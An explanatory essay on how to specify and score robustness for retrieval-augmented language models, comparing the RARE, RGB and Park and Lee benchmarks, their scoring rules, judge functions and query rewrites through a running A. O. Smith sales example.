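# Designing a robustness target for retrieval-augmented language models

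## What is a retrieval-augmented model, and why does it need a stated target?

A retrieval-augmented language model receives documents fetched for a question before it answers. An ordinary language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its replies from what it learned in training, so it lacks news from after its training ended and private material such as a client's files. Developers can sometimes train it further on the new material, but this requires access to the model's internal numbers, which many companies do not release, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. Fetching the relevant documents avoids both problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its training did not supply.

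The documents that a retrieval-augmented model fetches may be correct, irrelevant or false, and the model may or may not be able to answer correctly without them. A robustness target is a written statement of what the model should do in each of these cases. Anyone who scores such models assumes a target, even if they haven't written it down, because the same reply can be correct under one target and wrong under another.

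### How the text reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, a developer takes a collection of documents, called a corpus, and cuts it into passages short enough to search and read. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the term, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. In *RARE*, a robustness benchmark built from financial, economic and policy reports, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and took care not to split a table or paragraph.

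When a question arrives, a retriever ranks the passages against it. One family of retrievers, called sparse, matches words: a passage scores well if it contains the question's terms, especially rare ones. The other family, called dense, uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. Lewis and colleagues used a dense retriever. Writing $x$ for the question, $z$ for a passage, and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ and $\mathbf{d}(z)$ for their vectors, it gives each passage a probability

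$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right),$$

which grows as the two vectors line up. Sparse retrieval misses paraphrases, but it is often the safer choice for proper names and identifiers. Many systems therefore run both and merge the rankings, and some add a second model that reorders the best candidates.

The top few passages then go to the language model. In the original design the model read each passage separately, and the probability of a reply $y$ was a weighted sum over the $k$ best passages:

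$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

A passage that matched the question well counted for more. Most current systems are cruder and paste the passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes one reply from all of them. Zeng and colleagues supplied the top three passages in their retrieval tests.

Search has become more elaborate since 2020. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a shift from a single round of retrieval to agents that search in several steps. In the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues survey, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. After the search, the model still has to write a response given a question and some text.

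The question of what A. O. Smith's consolidated sales were in 2024 can serve as an example throughout. Zeng and colleagues include it as a worked case in the prompt for their benchmark. A. O. Smith makes water heaters and boilers in the United States. The accompanying passage puts sales at $3,818.1 million, down $34.7 million from $3,852.8 million in 2023. A. O. Smith (2025) reported the same two totals in its results release of January 30, 2025.

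Even in this easy case, the printed passage says "our sales" without naming the company, as happens when someone splits a long filing into pieces. A retriever searching for the word "Smith" would find no match in it, and the model's answer depends on an unchecked assumption that "our" refers to the right firm.

### What the model brings to the question

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from training alone, and a closed-book answer is one it gives without being supplied any text. The term "closed-book" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, who compared the task to an exam for which the student has to memorise everything beforehand. They trained models of several sizes to answer trivia questions without any documents. On the test set of TriviaQA, a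 collection of quiz questions, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, scored 29.1%, and the version with 11 billion scored 50.1%. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that accuracy also rose with size in another family of models. It also reports that supplying a passage with the answer raised accuracy at every size, though by a smaller proportion in the larger models, which had less left to gain.

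Whether a model has learned the answer to the running example depends partly on when its training data ends. If the data ends before January 30, 2025, the company had not yet reported its full-year total. If the data ends later, it may include the figure, but the model may or may not have learned it.

Developers can also choose how much factual knowledge a model gains in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they learn very few facts. When given reading-comprehension questions without the passages, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 1.9% correctly, compared with 39.7% for its ordinary counterpart. Such a model has to rely on the text it is given. Most deployed models, however, have already learned a large but patchy set of facts.

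When neither the store nor the text holds the answer, the model can abstain, which means replying that it lacks the answer and not offering one. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word more broadly for any refusal to answer a query, and includes a partial form in which the model first declines and then guesses anyway. The narrower definition used here excludes that form because a guess offers an answer.

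A model that does not abstain when it is uncertain often hallucinates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces when it could have admitted uncertainty. OpenAI's plain-language account of that work, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

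When the prompt contains retrieved text, "incorrect" can mean two things. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the instructions or the supplied material. An answer can have one fault without the other. Suppose a faulty passage gives A. O. Smith's 2024 sales as $3,852.8 million, which is the total for 2023. A model that repeats this number is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while a model that gives the correct figure, $3,818.1 million, is unfaithful to the passage.

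### One reply, two verdicts

The reply depends on three things that a tester can vary: the wording of the question, the content of the retrieved text, and what the model already knows, which the tester varies by choosing different questions or a different model. In much of machine learning, robustness means that a small change to the input does not change the output. This definition works well enough for the wording of the question, since a typo in the company's name should not change the sales figure in the reply.

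A model's reply should not always stay the same when the retrieved text changes. If a tester removes a figure from the passage, a model that has not memorized the figure should reply that it doesn't have it instead of giving a number. A model that kept giving numbers would be consistent, but it would be guessing. The tester therefore has to state in advance when the reply should stay the same and when it should change, and specifications differ on this.

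Suppose someone removes the answer, $3,818.1 million, from the A. O. Smith passage. They have to delete the whole sentence, because it also gives the 2023 total and the size of the decrease, and a reader could subtract one from the other to get the answer. The remaining text discusses water heater volumes in North America and weak sales in China. The model still answers $3,818.1 million because it saw the company's results in training.

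In RARE, Zeng and colleagues hold that a model should answer a question if either its parametric knowledge or the text it receives contains the answer, and abstain otherwise. Under this combined-knowledge rule, a model that can answer a question closed-book should still answer it correctly whatever text it receives.

In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee scored the same situation the opposite way. If none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer, they changed the expected reply to "unanswerable" and counted only that as accurate. Under this context-only rule for missing answers, a reply giving the true sales figure would be scored as wrong.

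| Reply, when the text lacks the figure but the model knows it | Zeng and colleagues' table | Park and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| $3,818.1 million | pass | fail |
| "unanswerable" | fail | pass |
| $3,852.8 million | fail | fail |

Both choices have advantages. Park and Lee point out that a plain "unanswerable" lets the rest of the system search again or fall back on a closed-book answer. Lewis and colleagues counted recall from memory as an advantage of their design. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their model was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer, whereas a system that can only copy answers from documents would score zero.

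The two rules can even appear in the same paper. In the RARE prompt, Zeng and colleagues tell the model to answer strictly from the supplied contexts and to return "no such info" if the question is unrelated to them. But under their table, the model must give the remembered figure, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would apparently lose the point.

The choice of which replies to count as correct can reverse the ranking of two models. Park and Lee sorted the replies to TriviaQA questions whose passages lacked the answer into three groups: "unanswerable", the true answer, and everything else, which they called hallucination. Gemma, a small model from Google, replied "unanswerable" to 58.63% of these questions and gave the true answer to 1.41%. For Orca2, a model of similar size, the shares were 14.19% and 11.51%. By Park and Lee's standard, which counts "unanswerable" as correct,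 Gemma scores about four times as high as Orca2. If only true answers count, as they did when Lewis and colleagues scored their own system, the same replies give Orca2 a score about eight times as high as Gemma's.

This reversal should be read with caution because Park and Lee instructed the models to report when the passages held no answer. A model that gave the correct answer from memory was therefore violating its instructions, and the shares would have been different under other instructions. Adding the two shares would also not give a combined-knowledge score, because some of the "unanswerable" replies may have come from models that could have answered correctly from memory, and the combined-knowledge rule would count those replies as failures.

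*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces this sort of disagreement to choices that evaluators tend to leave unstated. In its example, a model is given a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering might call it true. The paper argues that every such judgement presupposes a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model could see of it) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). A reply is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false given these three choices.

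Liu and colleagues' scheme also allows a claim to be "unknown", which is useful for the trimmed A. O. Smith passage. If that passage is the only reference, it neither supports nor contradicts the remembered figure of $3,818.1 million. The figure is then not a hallucination in their sense, although it still breaks a rule that the model must answer only from the text. Because an unsupported reply is not necessarily false, a target has to specify which of the two faults it covers.

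### Describing and specifying

Measuring what models do will not settle which rule they should follow. Papers on robustness often confuse such measurements with a target, which specifies what models should do. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the two unusually clearly. They first describe an ideal model, which answers correctly if the text and its parametric knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. They then examine how models actually behaved.

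Joren and colleagues used a language model to label whether each supplied text contained enough to answer its question. The labeller agreed with human judgement on 93% of a difficult set of 115 cases. When the text fell short, the leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Most or all of those answers are successes under the ideal that Joren and colleagues state, but every one violates a context-only rule. Some were probably lucky, since the questions included yes-or-no ones, which a blind guess has an even chance of getting right. A target based only on correctness will reward lucky guesses as well as answers the model knew.

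Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the drop is desirable, because text is supplied to make more questions answerable. The rest is a fault if the models began guessing at questions that neither the text nor their own knowledge could answer, and Joren and colleagues did find that models given insufficient text often answered wrongly when they should have abstained. Separating the desirable part of the drop from the guessing requires someone to decide which reply was right for each question, because the abstention rate alone can't distinguish them.

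## What should the model do in each combination of knowledge and text?

Zeng and colleagues split the combined-knowledge rule in two. If the model can answer a question closed-book, it must answer correctly whatever text it receives. Otherwise, it must take the answer from the text, or refuse if the text is incorrect or irrelevant.

RARE puts four kinds of text in front of the models. In plain words, its table of verdicts comes to this:

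| Text in the prompt | If the model knows the answer | If the model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| The correct passage in different words | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| The correct passage with its answer removed | Correct answer, from memory | Abstain |
| The top results of a real search | Correct answer | Correct answer if the results contain it, otherwise abstain |

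A model must never repeat a false claim from the text, whether or not it knows the right answer. Suppose someone forged the A. O. Smith passage so that it gave 2024 sales as $3,918.1 million. A model that remembered the real figure, $3,818.1 million, would have to answer with that figure. A model that didn't remember it would have to abstain, even if nothing in the passage looked wrong.

Under the table, two models can also give the same reply and get opposite grades. Suppose both read the A. O. Smith passage with the sales sentence cut out, and both reply "no such info". If only one of them had given the right figure closed-book, that model fails and the other passes. This is reasonable, since the failing model could have given its user the figure. But it makes scores harder to compare across models, because the more questions a model can answer correctly closed-book, the fewer cases it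 can pass by abstaining.

### Two earlier specifications

Parts of this table existed before RARE. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RGB, a benchmark that tests four abilities. Noise robustness means finding the answer when some documents are on topic but don't contain it, as when a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature retrieves reports on the 2021 prize. Negative rejection means declining to answer when no document contains the answer. Information integration means combining facts from several documents, such as the launch dates of ChatGPT's iPhone app and of its programming interface. Counterfactual robustness means spotting factual errors in the documents after a warning that they may contain some.

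Chen and colleagues controlled what the models knew by choosing the questions. To test counterfactual robustness, they had ChatGPT write questions it could already answer, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature (Abdulrazak Gurnah). They checked the answers by hand and then put wrong ones into the documents. To test the other abilities, they took questions from the latest news, so the models would have to rely on the documents.

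RGB therefore tests models that don't know the answer on text that omits it, and models that know the answer on text that contradicts it. It doesn't test models that know the answer on text that merely omits it. The combined-knowledge rule and the context-only rule require different behavior in this case, and RARE's table specifies one of the two.

Park and Lee described the ideal replies in three situations to the question of which building is the tallest in the world. If no document names the building, the reply should be "unanswerable". If one document is distracting, such as one stating that Mount Everest is the tallest mountain, the model should ignore it and take the answer from another document. If one document names the Burj Khalifa and another names Taipei 101, the reply should be "conflict", because the model cannot determine which is right.

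RARE has no "conflict" reply. Under its rules, a model that knows the answer must say Burj Khalifa. A model that doesn't know the answer apparently must say it too, because one of the documents contains it.

Park and Lee's results also show the danger of testing only one cell. On Natural Questions, when the documents lacked the answer, Gemma replied "unanswerable" 52.41% of the time, more often than any other model they tried. But it also gave that reply to 28.59% of the questions whose documents contained the answer, compared with only 0.7% for the small version of Llama 2. A benchmark of only unanswerable questions would reward Gemma for refusing too readily. RARE counts those needless refusals as failures, because every row with a correct passage requires an answer.

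### How the testers make each text

Zeng and colleagues sort text by lexical relevance (whether its wording resembles that of the correct passage) and answer relevance (whether it contains the answer).

| | Contains the answer | Lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worded like the correct passage | The correct passage itself | The passage with its answer removed |
| Worded differently | The passage after back-translation | Irrelevant text |

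In back-translation, a language model translates the passage into another language and back, which changes the wording but should preserve the facts. The A. O. Smith passage might return as "Revenue for 2024 came to $3,818.1 million, $34.7 million below the previous year's $3,852.8 million." Every model should still answer $3,818.1 million. There is a small risk that the translation will round the figure to $3.8 billion, in which case the passage would no longer contain the answer the tester expects.

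To make lexically similar text, the testers remove "the answer sentence/words" from the correct passage. In the running example, it matters whether they remove the whole sentence or only the words. If they remove only "$3,818.1 million", a model can still recover the figure by subtracting the decrease from the 2023 total. A model that didn't know the figure but worked it out this way would fail, because its cell in the table calls for abstention, while one that overlooked the subtraction and replied "no such info" would pass.

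Deleting the whole sentence avoids the problem here, and RARE's pipeline makes this easy because it stores the source sentence behind each fact. For a fact from a table, however, it stores only the relevant row, column and data. Annual reports contain many totals that a reader can calculate from nearby numbers, and the same figure may appear twice in a 600-token passage, once in a sentence and once in a table. To be sure the answer is gone, a tester has to try to derive it from the rest of the passage.

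Zeng and colleagues got the search results by running each original question through three dense retrievers (E5-Large-Instruct, Jina-Embedding-v3 and Stella-En-1.5B-v5) and taking the top three passages from each. The corpus includes 199 annual filings by large American companies, many of which presumably discuss "our sales in 2024", so a search for A. O. Smith's sales total could return the right passage, a passage about the wrong year, or a passage from another company.

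Irrelevant text, the fourth box in the grid above, has no row of its own in the table. It enters the benchmark only when a retriever happens to return some. Zeng and colleagues argue that real search results cover all four boxes, and they may well be right. But the retrieval score averages over everything the retriever returned, so it doesn't show how a model handles irrelevant passages in particular.

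Park and Lee's experiments suggest that the distinction is worth keeping. They wrote distracting documents by taking a sentence that answers a question, swapping its names for similar ones, and having a language model build a passage around the result. For the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, this produced a passage about Jesse Douglas, who received the first Fields Medal in mathematics. They then added one such document to the five that the retriever had found and calculated

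$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\text{correct replies that stay correct after the addition}}{\text{correct replies before it}} \times 100.$$

Mistral 7B correctly replied "unanswerable" to some questions from Natural Questions whose documents lacked the answer. It kept 74.63% of those replies when a random document was added, but only 49.25% when the added document was written to distract. Neither kind of document contains the answer, so a benchmark that pools them will give a score that depends on the proportion of each.

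RARE also contains no deliberately falsified text. Although Zeng and colleagues describe the lexically similar text as having a similar style but different answers, they only remove the answer and don't replace it. Their second rule covers what a model should do when retrieval is "incorrect", but the only incorrect text a model is likely to receive in the benchmark is a passage about the wrong company or year.

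This leaves out what may be the hardest condition. Park and Lee took questions that each model had previously answered correctly and added a document stating a similar but wrong answer. On Natural Questions, Gemma kept its correct answer 57.88% of the time and switched to the planted one 33.45% of the time. The largest Qwen1.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, did best but still lost more than one in six of its correct answers. When Park and Lee told the models to look for contradictions, Mistral identified 35.88% of them and Orca2 only 0.35%. In RGB, Chen and colleagues similarly found that even models that could already answer correctly and had received a warning tended to follow the documents. Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, but a good score on RARE would not show that they have become better at keeping a correct answer when a document contradicts it.

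### From single verdicts to scores

The table assigns a verdict to one reply. To write this in symbols, let $K = 1$ if the model can answer the question closed-book and $K = 0$ if it can't. Let $T = 1$ if the text contains the answer and $T = 0$ if it doesn't. With $a$ for the correct answer, the required reply is

$$r(K, T) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } K = 1 \text{ or } T = 1, \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } K = 0 \text{ and } T = 0. \end{cases}$$

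A judge function $f$ returns 1 if the model gives the required reply and 0 otherwise. Zeng and colleagues write it as $f(\phi(q, d), a)$, where $\phi(q, d)$ is the model's reply to question $q$ with text $d$, and $a$ is the correct answer. This is shorthand, because whether a reply such as "no such info" passes also depends on $K$ and $T$.

Let $v(q, d)$ stand for the verdict on the model's reply to question $q$ with text $d$. The four scores are averages of $v$ over different sets of cases. Query robustness keeps the correct passage $d_{\text{gt}}$ in place and varies the question over a set $Q'$ of altered versions, which include typos, synonyms, changes of grammar and added irrelevant information:

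$$\frac{1}{|Q'|} \sum_{q' \in Q'} v(q', d_{\text{gt}}).$$

Document robustness keeps the original question and varies the passage over the set $D'$ of altered versions:

$$\frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{d' \in D'} v(q, d').$$

Retrieval robustness also keeps the original question, but uses the search results $D_{\text{ret}}$ from the three retrievers:

$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ret}}|} \sum_{d' \in D_{\text{ret}}} v(q, d').$$

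Overall robustness pairs every version of the question with every version of the text, including the unaltered ones:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|\,|D|} \sum_{q' \in Q,\; d' \in D} v(q', d').$$

For instance, if a question has five versions and a passage has three, the model would write fifteen replies, and its overall score on that question would be the fraction that pass.

Zeng and colleagues ran the test on 6,000 questions, 2,000 each from company filings, OECD economic surveys, and reports by recipients of US housing grants. Half of the questions need a single fact, and the other half are "multi-hop", meaning the model has to join facts from different passages. GPT-4.1 extracted the facts from the documents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the question-answer pairs from 1 to 5 for reasonableness, clarity and correctness. Only pairs that scored above 3 on every scale went into the benchmark.

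The test covered nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, which may have had a slight advantage on questions built from facts it had selected.

| Model | Query | Document | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.542 |
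| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.422 |

Every model did worse on altered passages (document robustness) than on altered questions (query robustness). GPT-4.1 had the highest query score, 0.645, but its document score was only 0.438. The three GPT models had the three lowest document scores in the table. Zeng and colleagues call document robustness the universal weak point, which is slightly too strong, since Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini did even worse on real search results.

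Larger models usually scored higher overall, but Qwen3-32B scored just below Qwen3-14B, and GPT-4.1-mini scored well below the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-mini beat nano on both altered questions and altered passages, so its lower overall score seems to come from the search results, where it scored 0.351 against nano's 0.567. The models did best on company filings and worst on economic surveys, and in most domains they scored lower on multi-hop questions.

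These scores are easy to misread as accuracy. Qwen3-14B had a retrieval score of 0.602 with search results and a query score of 0.586 with the correct passage, though the correct passage should help more. Part of the reason may be that the query score uses altered questions while the retrieval score uses the original ones. Abstention also contributes, because "no such info" always fails when the correct passage is present but passes when the search misses and the model doesn't know the answer. A retrieval score of 0.6 can therefore include many questions that the model never answered.

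### When two answers count as the same

The judge also needs a way to tell whether a reply matches the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues first tidy up both strings and check whether they are identical or one contains the other. If that fails, they turn each string into a vector with an embedding model, E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, and compute the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert},$$

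which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A reply counts as correct if the similarity is above 0.9.

The embedding step is for answers in words. One worked example in RARE's prompt asks about Luxembourg's approach to public transport, and the answer is "Free public transport for all". A model that wrote "all public transport is free" would be right but fail a string match, and the similarity test could still accept its answer.

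Checking answers by embedding similarity after a failed string match can accept wrong numbers. Suppose a model misreads the A. O. Smith passage and reports the 2023 sales total, $3,852.8 million, instead of the following year's $3,818.1 million. The answer fails the string match, as it should, and then goes to an embedding model. The two figures share a currency, unit, length and several digits, so the embedding model may place them very close together. If their similarity exceeds 0.9, the benchmark marks the wrong year's sales as correct.

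*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2026) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between a market share that grew by 2% and one that grew by 20%. This doesn't establish how often RARE's judge is wrong; someone would have to check a sample of its verdicts by hand. The errors would mostly affect questions with numerical answers, and they would raise scores. Zeng and colleagues attribute the language models' good results on company filings to standard terminology and numerical data, but lenient marking of numbers could also have contributed.

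The string match also has a weakness. If a model gave Luxembourg's inflation as 12.9% when the correct answer was 2.9%, a plain containment check would pass it because "12.9%" contains "2.9%". It would be safer to extract the number and unit from each string, require the units to match and the numbers to agree within a stated tolerance, and keep the embedding test for answers in words.

### When following the prompt counts as a failure

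RARE's prompt, which restricts the model to the supplied contexts, conflicts with its table when the model knows an answer that the text lacks. A worked example in the prompt confirms the conflict. The question is how many homeless people received emergency shelter in Pittsburgh, the passage describes the city's housing programmes without giving that number, and the example's answer is "no such info". The passage is effectively lexically similar text, though the prompt doesn't call it that, so under this example the model should abstain on such text whether or not it knows the answer. Without the example, the prompt could be read as allowing the model to use its memory, because the instruction to return "no such info" covers only questions unrelated to the context, and a passage about A. O. Smith's finances is related to a question about A. O. Smith's sales.

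The older benchmarks did not have this problem because they scored models on what the instructions asked for. Chen and colleagues gave the models an exact sentence to use when the documents were insufficient, then counted how often it appeared. They told the models to report errors in false documents and supply the correct answer, which allows the use of memory. Park and Lee asked for the response "unanswerable" and gave credit for it.

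Zeng and colleagues conclude from the drop in scores on altered passages that the systems have difficulty using their internal knowledge, or refusing, when the documents lack the answer. Because of the mismatch, some of those systems may instead have known the answer and followed the instruction not to use it.

How much of the drop could this explain? Suppose a model reads perfectly, follows the prompt to the letter, and knows a share $k$ of the answers closed-book. It passes every back-translated passage. Of the passages with the answer removed, it passes only the share $1 - k$ on which it doesn't know the answer. If the two kinds of passage count equally and make up the whole document score, that score is

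$$\frac{1 + (1 - k)}{2} = 1 - \frac{k}{2}.$$

A model that does exactly as the prompt asks is still penalized, and the penalty grows with the share of answers it knows. A model that knew 10% of the answers would get 0.95, and one that knew 40% would get 0.80.

It cannot be the whole story, though. Even a model that knew everything would score 0.5 by this formula, and eight of the nine models scored lower than that. GPT-4.1's case can be taken a step further. Assume that it passed back-translated passages at the rate of its query score, 0.645. To average 0.438, it must then have passed only about 23% of the passages with the answer removed:

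$$2 \times 0.438 - 0.645 = 0.231.$$

If obedience explained all of the other 77%, GPT-4.1 would have to be able to answer 77% of the questions correctly from memory. That seems very unlikely for a test that includes the budget lines of local housing programmes. Many of the failures must have come from something else, such as guessing, working out the answer from the text left after the deletion, or abstaining in words that the judge didn't recognise.

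Anyone could check this with one more number per model, the share of questions it answered correctly closed-book, which is the share in the "knows" column. Zeng and colleagues don't report that number. They break down the four averages by domain, question type and alteration type, but not by column.

RARE's project page describes the questions as ones that models cannot answer "through memorization alone", unlike those in general-knowledge benchmarks. If that is right, the "knows" column is nearly empty, the discrepancy between the prompt and the table hardly matters, and the low document scores mostly reflect models that guessed when they should have abstained. RARE would then have barely tested the first of its two rules.

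The column may not be quite so empty. The economic surveys go back to 2020, and a sample question in the instructions for writing the benchmark is about Luxembourg's inflation rate in 2023, which a model trained in 2025 could easily have seen. The size of the column also depends on how the testers ran the closed-book check. If they used the same strict prompt without a passage, a model that followed it would have answered "no such info" to every question and been placed in the "does not know" column, where its later abstentions would pass. If the prompt instead invited answers from memory, the model would have been placed in the other column for every question it could answer, and its later abstentions on those questions would fail.

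## Which changes to a question should leave the answer unchanged?

If two questions ask the same thing, a robust model should treat them the same way. Zeng and colleagues build this into RARE's table by giving every verdict twice, once for the original question and once for its altered versions, and the two verdicts match in every row. Let $q'$ be an altered question that means the same as $q$, and let $r(q, d)$ be the reply that the target requires when the text is $d$. The invariance requirement is then

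$$r(q', d) = r(q, d) \quad \text{for every text } d.$$

The requirement also applies when the model should abstain. If it should reply "no such info" to the original question, it should give the same reply to a misspelled copy, provided the retrieved text is the same.

RARE alters questions in four ways. A software library called TextAttack introduces character errors and changes whole words, through typos or synonyms. A language model rewrites the grammar and adds irrelevant information. On the running example, the results might look like this:

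| Change | Question |
|---|---|
| None | What were A. O. Smith's consolidated sales in 2024? |
| Character error | What were A. O. Smith's consolidtaed sales in 2024? |
| Different word | What were A. O. Smith's consolidated revenues in 2024? |
| Rewritten grammar | In 2024, A. O. Smith had consolidated sales of how much? |
| Irrelevant addition | My neighbour just bought a boiler. What were A. O. Smith's consolidated sales in 2024? |

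With the correct passage in the prompt, every version should get the answer $3,818.1 million.

### Small edits that change the question

Zeng and colleagues found that changes to words lowered scores much more than other kinds of changes. Some of that drop may not reflect a weakness in the models, because changing a word can change the question. If a program replaces "sales" with "earnings", the question is about profit, and $3,818.1 million is no longer the right answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a similar problem with a language model that marked students' answers. Synonyms hurt its marking more than any other alteration, and the paper traces some of the errors to synonyms that changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar.

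A typo can also change the answer. If someone types 2023 instead of 2024, the question is still valid, but its answer is now $3,852.8 million. The person still wants the 2024 figure, but nothing in the question indicates that. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the original answers for garbled questions in *QE-RAG*, a benchmark of typing errors, because they assumed that so few wrong characters would not change what the user needed. But the model receives only the words, so the tester should ask whether they still express the same question, even when the user's need hasn't changed.

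A rewording that changes the units should also keep the quantity the same. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, accept "half an hour" as a substitute for "30 minutes" but reject "72 hours" for "8 days", which is 192 hours.

Adding an unrelated remark, like the one about the neighbour's boiler, should not change the answer, but adding "leaving out China" changes the figure the user wants. False premises are harder to classify. The answer to "Since A. O. Smith's sales rose in 2024, what did they come to?" is still $3,818.1 million, but sales fell that year, and a good reply would point this out. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) treats false premises and unrelated remarks as separate kinds of alteration. A tester who wants the ideal reply to stay the same should add only unrelated remarks.

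### Checking that the meaning survived

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) count a rewritten question as equivalent if a human annotator would give it the same correct answer. Thakur and colleagues have a language model judge whether a reader who sees only the rewrite would reach the same answer as for the original. This also rules out a rewrite such as "And what about their sales?", which makes sense only next to the original. Neither test is quite enough for yes-or-no questions, because different questions can have the same answer. For example, the answer is yes to both "Did A. O. Smith's sales fall in 2024?" and "Did A. O. Smith's sales in China fall in 2024?"

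To apply their definition, Cao and colleagues kept only rewrites whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.7 to that of the original question. Two people then checked a sample of 250 and found that 94.67% had the same answer as the original. The lowest rate was 86.7%, for typos in Natural Questions. The annotators rejected any typo or translation that changed more than two characters of a name. But smaller changes could still make a search by name fail, as in the paper's example that turns HMS Blankney, a British warship, into "HMS Blankey".

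Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter screen in *Same Question, Different Answers*. A language model judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original question, and a second model checked that each question implied the other. Human reviewers then examined about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and judged 92–98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset.

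A similarity threshold would probably accept a paraphrase that changes 2024 to 2023, since embedding models handle numbers poorly. A checklist is more reliable. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives a judge a checklist for rejecting any paraphrase that adds a condition or changes an entity, time, place or number. RARE could automate part of this check, because its pipeline stores the entities and the relation behind each question. Zeng and colleagues describe quality checks on the original questions but none on the altered ones.

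Settling the exclusions before seeing any results also helps, because researchers may be tempted to discard the rewrites that models failed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes an exclusion list made in advance, which removed 19 of 108 pairs for changes such as replacing "citizens" with "everyone".

### When the new question is ambiguous

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) set out to study changes that keep a question's meaning the same or very similar, but to create ambiguous versions, they told GPT-4o to make each question "unclear to answer". Some of the resulting changes are mild. For example, "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" is still a question about dates. But they also mention replacing "rapper" with "artist", which can make other answers correct. If the tester still accepts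 only the original answer, a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of the new question.

Suppose the running question becomes "What were Smith's sales in 2024?" If the only passage in the prompt is about A. O. Smith, the model should answer and name the company, so the user can notice if it misread the question. If another passage gives the sales of Smith & Wesson, the gunmaker, the model should ask which company the user means. If it can't ask, it could give both figures with their company names, or abstain if it has neither.

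RARE's table doesn't include clarifying questions, so asking one would presumably count as a failure wherever the table requires an answer. Some systems also can't hold a conversation. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), people put questions from their own research to an agent that searches and writes up what it finds. The agent didn't accept follow-up messages, so when a response fell short, they had to rewrite the whole question and submit it again. A tester can avoid the problem by leaving ambiguous versions of a question out of the invariance score and grading them separately.

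### Knowing the answer in one wording only

RARE tests whether a model knows an answer by asking the original question without any retrieved text, then uses that result to judge the model's answers to every altered version. This assumes that a model that can answer one wording closed-book can answer them all.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, without supplying documents. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% correctly in the original wording and 6.8% when each question was graded by the majority verdict across wordings. Yet for 39.8% of the questions, its replies to different wordings got different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted). The models ran without random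 sampling, so the changes in wording caused these differences.

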